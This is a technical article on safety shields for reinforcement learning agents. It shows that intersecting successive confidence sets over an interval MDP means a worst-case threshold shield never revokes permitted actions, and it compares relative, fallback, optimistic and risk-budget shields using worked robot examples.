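# Nested confidence sets for shields that only grow more permissive during learning

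## Shields computed from a model that is still being learned

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns a task by trial and error. It acts, observes what follows, collects a reward and adjusts its behaviour. Some trials can do harm, so a shield keeps the agent from taking actions that are too risky. The shield is a rule, computed from a model of the environment, that gives the set of actions the agent may take in each state.

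Often no model of the environment is available in advance, so the learning system estimates one from the agent's experience and recomputes the shield from time to time. A new shield may forbid an action that the previous one allowed, even though the action is no more dangerous than before. Nested confidence sets remedy this. A confidence set contains the probabilities that the data have not ruled out, and each new set is intersected with all the earlier ones so that a probability once ruled out stays ruled out.

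### States, actions and permitted actions

The usual model is a Markov decision process (MDP). It has finite sets of states and actions and, for each state s and action a, a probability P(s′ | s, a) of moving to each state s′. Only the current state and action affect what happens next. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state.

A safety specification defines which runs are safe. It can consist of a set of safe states and a horizon h, in which case a run is safe if it stays inside the set for h steps. A shield maps each state to a set of permitted actions. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, call this form a pre-shield because it acts before the agent chooses. Their software passes the permitted actions to the learning algorithm as a mask with one yes-or-no entry per action.

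With a known model, the risk of an action is the probability that the run becomes unsafe if the agent takes the action now and behaves as safely as possible afterwards. The shield permits every action whose risk does not exceed a threshold. In some states every action exceeds the threshold, and Pranger and Könighofer let the shield permit the least risky ones because the agent has to do something.

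### From counts to an interval MDP

If the agent has taken action a in state s n times and reached s′ in m of them, the natural estimate of P(s′ | s, a) is m/n. A shield that treats such estimates as the true probabilities can be unsafe when there is little data. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, built shields from 10 to 20,000 samples per state and action. Agents with shields that used plain estimates often earned good rewards, but at small to moderate sample sizes they frequently missed the required level of safety.

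An interval around the estimate takes account of the missing data. Hoeffding's inequality supplies one. For n independent attempts and a chosen error probability δ, the true probability lies within

w(n) = √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

of the estimate, with probability at least 1 − δ. The half-width w(n) falls with the square root of the amount of data, so halving it takes four times as many attempts.

The shield relies on the intervals for all of the model's unknown transitions being correct at once. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, therefore divide δ equally among the transitions. The chance that at least one interval misses the true value is then at most δ, the sum of the individual chances. Dividing δ makes each interval wider, but the width grows slowly because the number of transitions enters only through a logarithm.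 With δ = 0.1, going from one transition to a thousand makes each interval about 1.8 times as wide.

Together the intervals form an interval MDP, which has the same states and actions as before but gives each transition a range of probabilities instead of a single one. Huynh, Parker and Feng (2025), in *Optimization-Based Robust Permissive Synthesis for Interval MDPs*, describe it as a family of ordinary MDPs. Each member of the family has one probability from the range for each transition, chosen separately for each state and action so that the probabilities of the successors sum to one. If every interval contains the true probability, the true MDP belongs to the family.

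Galesloot and colleagues also assume that the modeller knows which transitions exist and lacks only their probabilities. Some assumption of this kind is hard to avoid because, as Hamel-De le Court and colleagues point out, a transition that has never occurred in many attempts may still be possible, and their intervals cannot rule it out. When they do not take the transition graph as known, they assume a minimum probability for every transition that exists.

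### The threshold shield

The shield has to decide about an action without knowing which member of the family is the true one, so it assumes the least favourable. Write C(s, a) for the set of successor distributions that the intervals allow after action a in state s. The worst-case safety value of a state with j steps to go, V_j(s), is 0 if the state is unsafe. If it is safe, V_0(s) = 1, and for j ≥ 1:

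Q_j(s, a) = the minimum, over all P in C(s, a), of Σ P(s′) · V_{j−1}(s′)

V_j(s) = the maximum of Q_j(s, a) over all actions a

Here Q_j(s, a) is the worst-case safety value of the action, meaning the probability of staying safe if the agent takes a, the transition probabilities are the worst ones consistent with the data, and the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. The recursion allows these worst-case probabilities to change from one step to the next, although in a fixed environment they stay the same. This can only lower the value, so any resulting error makes the estimate too cautious.

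The minimum is easy to find for intervals. For example, an action might have three possible successors: firm ground, with value 1 and a probability between 0.75 and 0.90; an edge, with value 0.8 and a probability between 0.05 and 0.20; and a hazard, with value 0 and a probability between 0.02 and 0.10. Each successor first gets its lower bound, which uses 0.82 of the probability. The remaining 0.18 goes to the worst successors first, so 0.08 raises the hazard to its upper bound of 0.10, and the other 0.10 raises the edge to 0.15. The value is 0.75 × 1 + 0.15 × 0.8 + 0.10 × 0 = 0.87, which gives a worst-case risk of 0.13.

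The threshold shield compares this value with a tolerated risk θ. It permits action a in state s if

Q_h(s, a) ≥ 1 − θ.

In the example, the shield permits the action at θ = 0.15 and blocks it at θ = 0.10. Galesloot and colleagues use a strict inequality in the definition, which matters only for an action exactly at the threshold. Their specification is also slightly richer, since it requires the agent to reach a target without passing through an unsafe state. The values follow the same recursion, but without a step limit.

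If the true MDP lies in the family, the worst value over the family cannot exceed the true value, so an action that passes the test in the worst case also passes it in the true MDP. The family contains the true MDP with probability at least 1 − δ, so all permissions are correct with at least that probability. Galesloot and colleagues designed the shield for offline learning, where the agent learns from a fixed dataset and the shield has to be computed only once. In their largest test, a Pacman maze with about 118,000 states, the worst one per cent of shielded runs scored better than the average unshielded run at every dataset size.

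The risk of a whole run can exceed the threshold θ, because the test counts only the risk ahead of the current state and ignores the risk the agent has already taken. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) gives a three-stage example. At each of the first two stages, the agent can choose an action that fails with probability 0.1 or one that never fails. The third stage has a single action, which fails with probability 0.1. With θ = 0.20, the shield permits the risky action at the first stage, because that action followed by the safest continuation fails with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. The same calculation gives 0.19 at the second stage, so the shield permits the risky action there too. An agent that takes the risky action at both stages fails with probability 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271.

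A shield can also fail when its lookahead is shorter than the run. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which the agent commits to one of two roads for 100 steps. With θ = 0.05 and a lookahead of 75 steps or fewer, its final policies were unsafe in 40.1% of episodes, the same as without a shield.

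Some shields do bound the risk of the whole run. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues propose one that carries a budget of remaining risk from step to step, so the actions it permits depend on more than the current state. Huynh and colleagues solve an optimisation problem to choose the permitted actions of all states jointly, so that every policy confined to those actions meets the requirement from the start state. Heck and colleagues prove that for any risk limit strictly between 0 and 1, there are MDPs in which no shield can both keep every policy within the limit and leave every safe policy unchanged. The threshold shield does not bound the risk of the whole run, but it takes little computation and needs no memory.

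### A robot with a fast action

For example, a robot might cross a floor using either a slow action that never slips or a fast action that slips into a hazard with an unknown probability p. If the robot does not slip, it reaches a place where it can remain safe. The worst-case safety value of the fast action is then 1 − u, where u is the upper bound on p. With θ = 0.10, the shield permits the fast action if u is at most 0.10 and blocks it otherwise.

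Suppose the data come from supervised trials, so the number of attempts n grows whether or not the shield permits the action, and let δ = 0.05 for this one interval. The half-width is then √(1.844/n). Even a robot that never slips needs 185 attempts before the upper bound on its slip probability drops to 0.10. If it slips in one attempt out of twenty, it needs about 740.

### Updates and revocation

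A shield for an agent that learns online is updated repeatedly. At update k, the system pools all the transitions counted so far and computes new estimates and intervals, which together make up the confidence set C_k. It then computes the worst-case safety values over C_k and applies the threshold. The agent continues under the new shield, adding its experience to the counts, until update k + 1 some number of episodes later. *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Simão and colleagues, 2022) uses the same loop to recompute a cautious policy instead of a shield, and Brorholt and colleagues use the shield of Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen in this loop. The guarantee for the offline shield concerns a single dataset. Guaranteeing that all the sets C_1, C_2, … contain the truth at once, known as time-uniform coverage, is a stronger statistical requirement.

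One might expect the shield to become steadily more permissive as the data accumulate, since the intervals get narrower. They do get narrower, but they also move. Suppose that the true slip probability of the fast action is 0.05, and that three updates find the following:

| Update | Attempts | Slips | Estimate | Half-width | Upper bound | Does the shield permit the fast action? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
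| 1 | 400 | 12 | 0.030 | 0.068 | 0.098 | yes |
| 2 | 600 | 28 | 0.047 | 0.055 | 0.102 | no |
| 3 | 1,000 | 50 | 0.050 | 0.043 | 0.093 | yes |

All three intervals contain the true value, and the fast action is within the tolerated risk throughout. By chance, the first 400 attempts went slightly better than average and the next 200 slightly worse. Between updates 1 and 2, the half-width fell by 0.012 but the estimate rose by 0.017, so the upper bound crossed the threshold. Removing an action that an earlier shield permitted is called a revocation.

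These numbers are not unusual. If m new attempts slip at rate r, the estimate p̂ moves by m(r − p̂)/(n + m), and the upper bound rises whenever this exceeds the decrease in the half-width, w(n) − w(n + m). For a small batch, that happens when r exceeds the old estimate by more than about half the old half-width. A single slip has r = 1, so a system that recomputed its shield after every attempt would see the bound rise at almost every slip. If it had done so after update 1, a slip on attempt 401 would have raised the bound from 0.098 to just over 0.100, and the shield would have revoked an action already tried 400 times.

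Other ways of forming intervals behave similarly. Suilen and colleagues note that a newly learned interval need not lie inside the previous one. They consider this an advantage because it lets their method correct a bad early estimate or follow a changing environment. In their example, the interval for a transition with true probability 0.1 is [0.2, 0.4] at an intermediate stage and [0.05, 0.17] later.

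Revoking an action can undo part of what the agent has learned. Most learning algorithms value a state by estimating the reward the agent will collect from there on if it chooses well. If the best route uses the fast action, the estimates for all the states along that route include the time it saves. Once the shield withdraws the action, those estimates are too high, and the agent needs new experience to correct them. Brorholt and colleagues saw rewards drop after a shield update in three of their five environments, and they explain that the agent "effectively experiences a different environment". That update replaced almost the whole shield, so revocation was only part of the change. The shield can also revoke the fast action after the robot has entered a corridor that it meant to leave by that action.

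Without supervised trials, an action that the shield revokes by mistake may stay blocked. An agent that obeys its shield stops taking the action, and without further attempts the interval does not change. In the table, the upper bound would stay at 0.102 after update 2, and the robot would never regain an action whose true risk is half of what the shield tolerates.

Revoking a permission is sometimes right. If p were 0.15, the permission at update 1 would have been a mistake, and withdrawing it at update 2 would have corrected that mistake. The upper bound alone is not enough to tell whether a revocation is correct. Some methods nevertheless rule out revocation from the start. The control algorithm in *Safety and optimality in learning-based control at low computational cost* (2025) follows SafeOpt, which tries new settings only within a set believed to be safe and requires that this set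 never shrink.

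## Why intersecting the confidence sets makes the permitted actions grow

The shield in the robot example revoked the fast action because it used only the newest confidence set, which can contain probabilities that an earlier set ruled out. Update 1 ruled out slip probabilities above 0.098, but update 2 allowed values up to 0.102 again, so the shield blocked the action.

The running intersection keeps such values out. Let B_0 be the set of all transition probabilities that are possible on the known transition graph. At update k, the system computes

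B_k = B_{k−1} ∩ C_k,

so B_k contains the probabilities that lie in every confidence set from C_1 to C_k. Each B_k is a subset of the previous one, which makes the sets nested. The shield then takes the worst case over B_k instead of C_k and applies the same threshold as before. In the learning loop of Brorholt and colleagues, the intersection would be one extra step between estimating the model and recomputing the shield. Sui, Zhuang and colleagues (2018), in *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, apply the same rule to intervals around the values of an unknown function.

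For an interval MDP, the intersection takes the larger of the two lower bounds and the smaller of the two upper bounds. The table extends the earlier example of an action that can lead to firm ground, an edge or a hazard, adding a second update with made-up bounds. The values of the three successors stay the same.

| Successor | Value | Update 1 | Update 2 | Intersection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm ground | 1 | 0.75–0.90 | 0.80–0.92 | 0.80–0.90 |
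| Edge | 0.8 | 0.05–0.20 | 0.04–0.16 | 0.05–0.16 |
| Hazard | 0 | 0.02–0.10 | 0.03–0.12 | 0.03–0.10 |
| **Worst-case risk** | | **0.130** | **0.136** | **0.120** |

Using update 2 alone raises the worst-case risk from 0.130 to 0.136, so a shield with θ = 0.13 would revoke the action. The intersection lowers the risk to 0.120.

### The growth theorem

Write A_k(s) for the permitted-action set in state s after update k, meaning the actions whose worst-case safety value over B_k is at least 1 − θ. If B_k still contains at least one distribution for every state and action, then

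A_{k−1}(s) ⊆ A_k(s) for every state s.

B_k describes a smaller family of MDPs than B_{k−1}, so for any policy, the least favourable MDP in the smaller family is no worse than the least favourable one in the larger family. The proof makes this precise for each action by induction on the number of steps remaining.

Let Q_j^old and V_j^old be the worst-case safety values over B_{k−1}, and let Q_j^new and V_j^new be those over B_k. We claim that the new values are nowhere lower than the old ones. With no steps left, the value is 1 in safe states and 0 in unsafe states regardless of the confidence set, so the old and new values are equal.

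Now suppose that V_{j−1}^new(s′) ≥ V_{j−1}^old(s′) in every state s′. Take any safe state s, any action a and any distribution P in the new set B_k(s, a). Then

Σ P(s′) · V_{j−1}^new(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′) · V_{j−1}^old(s′) ≥ Q_j^old(s, a).

The left inequality holds because probabilities are never negative, so raising the values cannot lower their weighted average. The right inequality holds because P also lies in the old set B_{k−1}(s, a), and Q_j^old(s, a) is the minimum over that set.

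Both inequalities hold for every P in the new set, including the least favourable one, so Q_j^new(s, a) ≥ Q_j^old(s, a). Taking the maximum over actions gives V_j^new(s) ≥ V_j^old(s), which also holds in unsafe states because both values are 0 there. By induction, these inequalities hold up to the horizon h. An action that passed the test at update k − 1 had Q_h^old(s, a) ≥ 1 − θ, so Q_h^new(s, a) ≥ 1 − θ and the action passes again.

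The left inequality is a standard fact about robust MDPs, which are MDPs with sets of transition probabilities. It is usually called the monotonicity of the robust Bellman operator, which is one step of the recursion. *On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with L_p Uncertainty Sets* (2026), for example, proves it as a step in showing that no policy can do better than the optimal values. Only the right inequality depends on the sets being nested.

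The same argument applies at every update, so A_1(s) ⊆ A_2(s) ⊆ A_3(s), and so on. Each action can be added only once in each state, so with 400 states and four actions, the permitted-action sets can change at most 1,600 times, however many updates there are. A policy that uses only actions from an early set also obeys every later shield, so the highest reward that a policy can achieve under the shield never falls. The agent may still underestimate a state because it has not yet tried a newly permitted action, but its estimates no longer include rewards that the shield has made unreachable.

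### Specifications without a step limit

Under some specifications, which have no horizon, a run is safe only if it never enters an unsafe state. As the number of steps j grows, V_j(s) never increases, because staying safe for longer is never easier. It also cannot fall below 0, so it converges. The new values are at least as high as the old ones for every j, so the new limit is at least as high as the old one.

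*Solving Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) proves that the recursion converges to the exact worst-case value for intervals and, more generally, for polytopes, which are sets with finitely many flat sides. The theorem concerns total cost, but it also applies to risk if entering an unsafe state is assigned a cost of 1. The paper also proves that without a step limit, the worst case is the same whether the probabilities stay fixed or change from step to step, so the extra caution of the finite-horizon recursion disappears as the horizon goes to infinity.

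The argument also applies to the specification of Galesloot and colleagues, in which the agent has to reach a target. The recursion then starts from 1 in the target states and 0 elsewhere, and the values rise towards their limit instead of falling.

In practice the computation has to stop after finitely many steps. The values V_j approach their limit from above, so stopping early overstates safety. Two successive updates may also stop at different distances from their limits. The computed value can then fall even though the exact value has risen, and the shield revokes an action because of this numerical error.

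An upper bound on the risk avoids both problems. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues build their shield from a function β that gives each state a number between 0 and 1. If one step of the worst-case recursion for the risk does not raise β in any state, then β is an upper bound on the worst-case risk in every state. A β that meets this condition on B_{k−1} also meets it on B_k, because the worst case over a smaller set is no worse. At each update, the system can therefore start from the old β and apply the recursion over the new set as many times as computing time allows. No application raises β, so the computed permissions can only grow, even if the computation stops early.

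However, the bound can stay too high. Suppose waiting is the only action in some state, and the robot can wait there safely forever. The risk there is 0, but if β starts at 1 in that state, the recursion keeps it at 1. Meggendorfer and colleagues describe the same problem and solve it by merging the states of such a loop into one before the recursion starts.

### What the theorem assumes

The proof works only if both values are worst cases, because the minimum over a set can only rise as the set shrinks. A shield that uses the most favourable probabilities takes the maximum instead, which can only fall, so the shield gets stricter as its sets shrink.

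The specification must also stay the same from one update to the next, or the values with no steps to go could differ. The last step of the proof requires the same horizon and θ at both updates. The states, actions and possible transitions must match too, since otherwise the system would be intersecting sets that describe different models. The theorem covers only actions that pass the threshold test, not the least risky actions that a shield may permit when no action passes.

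The argument also assumes that the possible distributions for one state and action do not depend on the probabilities anywhere else. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, calls such sets sa-rectangular, after the state s and the action a. With sa-rectangular sets, finding the worst case takes a separate minimisation for each action, which is the minimum in the definition of Q_j. If C_1 and C_2 are both sa-rectangular, then so is their intersection, because it also puts separate conditions on each state and action.

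The premise fails when the probabilities are linked. Suppose the robot has to cross two stretches of floor, and the engineers know only that the two slip probabilities add up to 0.10. In the worst case, one stretch has the whole 0.10, so the total risk is 0.10. The recursion treats each stretch separately, so it uses 0.10 for both and gives a risk of 1 − 0.9² = 0.19.

Grand-Clément proves that a recursion of this kind gives the correct worst case for every reward function and starting state exactly when the set, with all mixtures of its members included, lets the probabilities in different states vary independently. Without this condition, the permitted actions still grow, because both the exact value and the recursion's value can only rise as the set shrinks. But the recursion then gives only a lower bound on the worst-case safety value, so the shield may block actions that it could permit.

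### Growth without safety

The growth theorem shows that the set of permitted actions never shrinks, not that those actions are safe. Its proof uses neither the data nor the true probabilities, so it would hold even if the confidence sets were arbitrary. By default, Brorholt and colleagues use an estimator that starts from a prior interval for each transition and updates the endpoints as transitions are counted. Unlike their Hoeffding intervals, these intervals have no statistical guarantee for finite data. Intersecting them would prevent revocations just as well, as long as the intersection stayed nonempty, but the resulting shield would have no safety guarantee.

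For safety, B_k must contain the true probabilities. Since B_k is the intersection of C_1 to C_k, every one of these sets must contain them. A shield that uses C_k alone requires only C_k to contain them.

When all the confidence sets are correct, the chain of permitted actions never includes an action that a shield computed from the true probabilities would forbid. The theorem does not guarantee that the chain eventually includes every action that shield would permit. Whether it does depends on how much data the agent collects about each action.

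### The robot with five checks

Suppose again that the fast action has a true slip probability of 0.05, and let θ = 0.10. The operators decide in advance to recompute the shield after 250, 500, 600, 1,000 and 2,000 attempts. They want all five intervals to be correct at once with probability at least 0.95, so they split δ = 0.05 equally among them. Each interval then has an error probability of 0.01 and, after n attempts, a half-width of √(ln 200 / (2n)).

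| Check | Attempts | Slips | Estimate | Half-width | Upper bound from C_k | Permitted? | Upper bound from B_k | Permitted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | 6 | 0.024 | 0.1029 | 0.1269 | no | 0.1269 | no |
| 2 | 500 | 13 | 0.026 | 0.0728 | 0.0988 | yes | 0.0988 | yes |
| 3 | 600 | 23 | 0.038 | 0.0664 | 0.1048 | no | 0.0988 | yes |
| 4 | 1,000 | 48 | 0.048 | 0.0515 | 0.0995 | yes | 0.0988 | yes |
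| 5 | 2,000 | 100 | 0.050 | 0.0364 | 0.0864 | yes | 0.0864 | yes |

The first 500 attempts had unusually few slips, since an average run would have had 25. A shield that uses C_k alone permits the fast action at check 2, revokes it at check 3 and permits it again at check 4. The running intersection keeps the bound of 0.0988 from check 2 until check 5 gives a tighter one. Keeping the old bound is correct because all five intervals contain the true value.

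The table again assumes supervised trials. If the trials ended at check 3, the shield based on C_3 would block the action permanently, but the shield based on the running intersection would let the robot keep using the action and collecting data.

A variation of the example shows that the set of permitted actions can keep growing even when some of those actions are unsafe. Suppose the true slip probability is 0.15, but a faulty sensor records only 13 slips in the first 500 attempts and works properly afterwards. By check 5 the system will have recorded about 238 slips in 2,000 attempts. C_5 then runs from 0.083 to 0.155, and a shield based on it alone would block the fast action. But the running intersection keeps the upper bound from check 2 and runs from 0.083 to 0.0988, so the shield still permits the fast action, whose true risk is one and a half times the tolerated level.

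### Keeping the earlier permissions instead

A simpler way to prevent revocations is to compute each shield from C_k alone and permit every action that any shield so far has permitted. This union of permitted actions can only grow, and the system stores only one yes-or-no entry for each state-action pair. The statistical requirement is no weaker, because a permission from an early update is only as reliable as the confidence set behind it.

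The running intersection permits at least as much as the union. B_k is a subset of every earlier confidence set, so the proof of the growth theorem also works with any of those sets in place of B_{k−1}. For example, an action that passes the test over C_1 also passes it over B_k.

Sometimes the intersection permits more. Suppose a route crosses two stretches of floor, and the robot can slip on either. At one update the upper bounds on the two slip probabilities are 0.04 and 0.08, and at the next they are 0.08 and 0.04. The worst-case risk of the route is the same both times:

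1 − 0.96 × 0.92 = 0.117.

With θ = 0.10, neither update permits the route, so the union does not permit it. The intersection takes the 0.04 bound for the first stretch from one update and the 0.04 bound for the second stretch from the other. The worst-case risk is then 1 − 0.96² ≈ 0.078, which is below θ, so the shield permits the route.

When each update pools all the data so far, an upper bound will rarely jump from 0.04 to 0.08. Such jumps are more likely in a system that computes each confidence set from a separate batch of data, if one batch has many attempts on the first stretch and the next has many on the second. The growth theorem covers these sets too. But the intersection has an advantage even without large jumps. In the example with the edge and the hazard, the worst-case risk was 0.130 at one update and 0.136 at the other, but 0.120 over the intersection. With a tolerated risk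 of 0.125, the intersection would permit the action and the union would still block it.

### Which sets are easy to intersect

Intervals are the most convenient sets to intersect. The system stores only two numbers for each transition, the highest lower bound and the lowest upper bound so far, however many updates there have been. The result is still an interval MDP, so no new algorithm is needed. Galesloot and colleagues point out that PRISM and Storm, two programs that compute probabilities for such models, can already find the worst-case values. The intervals can come from different formulas. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use Clopper–Pearson intervals, which rely on the exact binomial distribution, and a system could intersect these with Hoeffding intervals from an earlier update.

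Other confidence sets limit the distance between the whole estimated distribution P̂ and the true one. An L1 ball contains every distribution P for which the sum of |P(s′) − P̂(s′)| over all successors s′ is at most a given radius. A Kullback–Leibler ball replaces this sum with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of how much two distributions differ.

With three or more successors, the intersection of two overlapping balls is usually not a ball. For three successors, an L1 ball is a regular hexagon, unless it is so large that part of the hexagon would require negative probabilities. Two hexagons with different centres generally overlap in a region that is not a regular hexagon. The growth theorem still applies because its proof does not depend on the shape of the sets, but the worst-case step takes more computation.

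For a single L1 ball, that step is almost as easy as for intervals. Meggendorfer and colleagues note that sorting the successors by value and shifting probability in that order is enough. *Partial Policy Iteration for L1-Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2020) gives an algorithm that takes slightly more than linear time, and reports speed-ups of up to four orders of magnitude over a leading linear-programming solver.

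Optimizing over an intersection of several L1 balls generally requires a linear program. The usual formulation has one variable for each successor, plus one for each pair of a successor and a ball. With 10 successors and 100 updates, that makes 1,010 variables for a single action in a single state. In a model the size of the Pacman maze, with four actions in each state, the system would solve about 472,000 such programs at every step of the recursion. Removing balls that no longer constrain the intersection would make the programs smaller.

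The gap is also large for Kullback–Leibler balls. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) studies sets that link the actions within a state. With one ball per state, a step of the recursion in its algorithm takes only logarithmically longer than in an ordinary MDP. A general-purpose interior-point solver's running time grows in practice with the cube of the number of states and the cube of the number of actions. An intersection of Kullback–Leibler balls has curved sides, so a linear program cannot describe it exactly, and the specialised method for one ball no longer applies.

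Enclosing each ball in intervals and intersecting those takes less computation. In an L1 ball of radius r, no probability can differ from its estimate by more than r/2, because any increase in some probabilities must be matched by an equal decrease in others. The intersected intervals contain B_k, so they contain the true distribution whenever B_k does. They are also nested, so the growth theorem applies to them. The shield becomes somewhat stricter, because the intervals allow several probabilities to be off by r/2 in the same direction at once.

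Replacing B_k with the smallest ball that contains it would also keep the worst-case step quick to compute, but the shield could then again revoke actions it had permitted. If B_k is long and thin, the smallest ball around it can extend beyond the ball from the previous update, so the shield would have to account for probabilities it had already ruled out.

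## Shields whose permitted actions can still shrink

The growth theorem covers shields that compare worst-case safety values with a fixed threshold, in a model whose states and possible transitions stay the same. Many published shields work differently. Intersecting the confidence sets does not prevent some of them from revoking permitted actions, and for one kind it causes the set of permitted actions to shrink whenever it changes.

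### Thresholds relative to the best action

In some states every action is risky, so a shield with a fixed threshold would leave the agent nothing to do. A relative threshold compares each action with the safest one in the same state. Tappler, Pranger and colleagues (2022), in *Automata Learning meets Shielding*, permit action a in state s if

Q(s, a) ≥ λ · V(s),

where V(s) is the safety value of the best action and λ is a fixed fraction, 0.95 in their experiments. The best action always passes.

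Suppose a robot can leave a room by a ramp or a bridge, both with a worst-case safety value of 0.80, and let λ = 0.9. The shield permits both actions because their values exceed the threshold λV(s) = 0.9 × 0.80 = 0.72, where V(s) is the highest action value in the state. If new data raise the ramp's value to 0.95, the threshold rises to 0.855 and the shield revokes the bridge, whose value is still 0.80. Nested sets guarantee only that no value falls, so a rise in one action's value can still revoke another action. A permission becomes permanent once the action's own value reaches λ, because V(s) cannot exceed 1 and the threshold therefore cannot exceed λ.

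*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) compares risks instead of safety values. Its shield permits an action if a fixed fraction of the action's risk is no greater than the lowest risk in the state. In the example, the bridge's risk stays at 0.20 while the other action's risk falls from 0.20 to 0.05, so the shield still permits the bridge only if the fraction is 0.25 or less. The rule becomes very strict as the lowest risk approaches zero. If a slow action has no risk in the model, the shield blocks every action that has any risk, unless the fraction is zero.

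A small change to the rule of Tappler and colleagues ensures that the set of permitted actions never shrinks. Let U(s) be the highest safety value any policy could reach from s under the most favourable probabilities in B_k, and permit an action if its worst-case safety value is at least λ · U(s). As the confidence sets shrink, the worst-case value never falls and U(s) never rises, so a permitted action stays permitted. If B_k contains the true probabilities, the action also passes the relative test in the true MDP, because its true value is at least the worst-case value and the true best value is at most U(s).

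The modified rule is stricter, and at first it may permit nothing. If the data allow any value between 0.80 and 0.97 for the ramp, the threshold is at least 0.873, and neither the ramp nor the bridge passes. The shield then needs a separate rule for states where it permits no action, which relative thresholds were meant to make unnecessary.

### The fallback when no action passes

Galesloot et al. and Brorholt et al. keep the fixed threshold and add a fallback. If no action in a state meets the threshold, the shield permits every action whose worst-case safety value is within κ of the best one. Once any action meets the threshold, the fallback no longer applies and the shield blocks every action that doesn't.

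The table follows one state of a made-up driving task with θ = 0.05 and κ = 0.01, the default values of Brorholt and colleagues. The confidence sets are nested, so no value falls.

| Update | Brake | Swerve | Continue | Rule that applies | Permitted actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.895 | 0.892 | fallback | brake, swerve, continue |
| 2 | 0.930 | 0.925 | 0.915 | fallback | brake, swerve |
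| 3 | 0.955 | 0.945 | 0.935 | threshold | brake |
| 4 | 0.965 | 0.958 | 0.940 | threshold | brake, swerve |

At update 2 the shield revokes "continue" because the best value is now more than 0.01 above that of "continue". A relative threshold has the same effect. At update 3 braking passes the threshold of 0.95, and the shield revokes "swerve". From then on the growth theorem applies to this state, and the shield permits "swerve" again at update 4.

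With nested sets, each state can switch from the fallback to the threshold only once, because the value of its best action never falls. A shield that uses only the newest confidence set can switch back and forth. Even a single switch per state can affect much of the model. In experiments by Brorholt and colleagues, most shields based on worst-case values relied mainly on the fallback until their first update with data.

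Keeping the fallback permissions after the change would prevent these revocations, but the shield would then permit actions whose worst-case risk exceeds θ in states where the agent has an acceptable alternative, so revoking the permissions is better. Galesloot and colleagues avoid the issue in their safety guarantee by assuming that every state has an action that passes.

The overview article *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* suggests two other fallbacks, which are to allow a predefined action, such as braking or landing, or to allow only the safest action available. Either choice leaves fewer permissions to revoke, but the predefined action may fail the threshold test once another action passes, and the safest action may change from one update to the next.

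### Optimistic shields

A worst-case shield can prevent the agent from collecting the data that would show an action is safe. Brorholt and colleagues therefore also test an optimistic shield, which uses the most favourable probabilities in the confidence set. If the risk of an action lies between 10% and 30% and the tolerated risk is 20%, the worst-case shield blocks the action and the optimistic shield permits it.

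An optimistic shield's safety values are maxima over the confidence set. When the sets are nested, these maxima never rise, so the set of permitted actions can only shrink.

If the sets contain the true probabilities, the optimistic shield permits every action that a shield computed from the true MDP would permit, and the worst-case shield permits only actions that this true shield would permit. The true set of permitted actions therefore lies between the other two, and nested sets narrow the gap from both sides. If only the optimistic shield permits an action, the data are not yet sufficient to determine whether the true shield would permit it.

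An optimistic shield can allow many failures when an action is unsafe. Suppose the robot with five checks and θ = 0.10 now slips with probability 0.15 when it takes the fast action, and its estimates are accurate. After 1,000 attempts the lower bound is 0.15 − 0.0515 = 0.0985, so the shield still permits the action. At the next check, after 2,000 attempts, the lower bound is 0.1136 and the shield blocks the action. By then the robot has slipped about 300 times. A worst-case shield with correct intervals would never have permitted the action.

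### A budget for the risk of the whole run

The shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues limits the probability that a run ever becomes unsafe. It keeps a budget b of remaining risk, which starts at that limit and changes after every step. The function β is again an upper bound on the worst-case risk in each state, and it equals 1 in unsafe states.

In each state the agent chooses a probability ρ(a) for every action a, and it also divides its remaining risk among the possible futures. For each action it assigns every successor s′ a new budget v_a(s′), which must lie between β(s′) and 1. The shield permits the choice if

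Σ ρ(a) · [ maximum, over all P in C(s, a), of Σ P(s′) · v_a(s′) ] ≤ b,

where the outer sum runs over the actions and the inner one over the successors. In words, the worst-case expected budget after the step may not exceed the present budget. An unsafe state always receives a budget of 1, so the probability of ever reaching one cannot exceed the initial budget.

The three-stage example of Heck and colleagues shows the budget at work. The risky action and the last stage each fail with probability 0.1. The exact β is 0.1 at every stage, and the limit is 0.20. If the agent takes the risky action at the first stage, it needs 0.1 + 0.9v ≤ 0.20, which leaves a budget v of at most 0.111 for the second stage. Taking the risky action there for certain would need 0.19. The agent may still take it with a probability of about 12%, because

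0.12 × 0.19 + 0.88 × 0.10 ≈ 0.111.

An agent that plays safe at the first stage still has the full 0.20 of risk available at the second, where it is allowed to take the risky action with probability 1. The threshold shield let the total risk reach 0.271.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compute the shield once, from a fixed set of samples, so they do not examine how it changes between updates. However, their definition implies that if the confidence sets are nested and the new β is nowhere higher than the old one, the new shield permits every choice that the old shield permitted for the same state and budget. For any choice that the old shield permitted in state s with budget b, every successor budget was at least the old β, so it is also at least the new one. The worst case over the smaller set is no higher than before, so the inequality still holds.

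With nested sets, the system can meet the condition on β by starting each update from the old β. A policy that obeyed the old shield from the start of a run also obeys the new one if it divides its budget the same way.

Despite this result, an agent can have fewer choices when it returns to a state than it had before. Suppose an update adds the risky action at the first stage of the example. An agent that takes it uses up some of its risk budget, so it reaches the second stage with 0.111 instead of 0.20 and can no longer take the risky action there with probability 1.

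If the sets are not nested, an update during a run can raise the exact worst-case risk of the current state above the agent's remaining budget, and then no choice satisfies the inequality. With nested sets and a β that never rises, the safest action always remains available.

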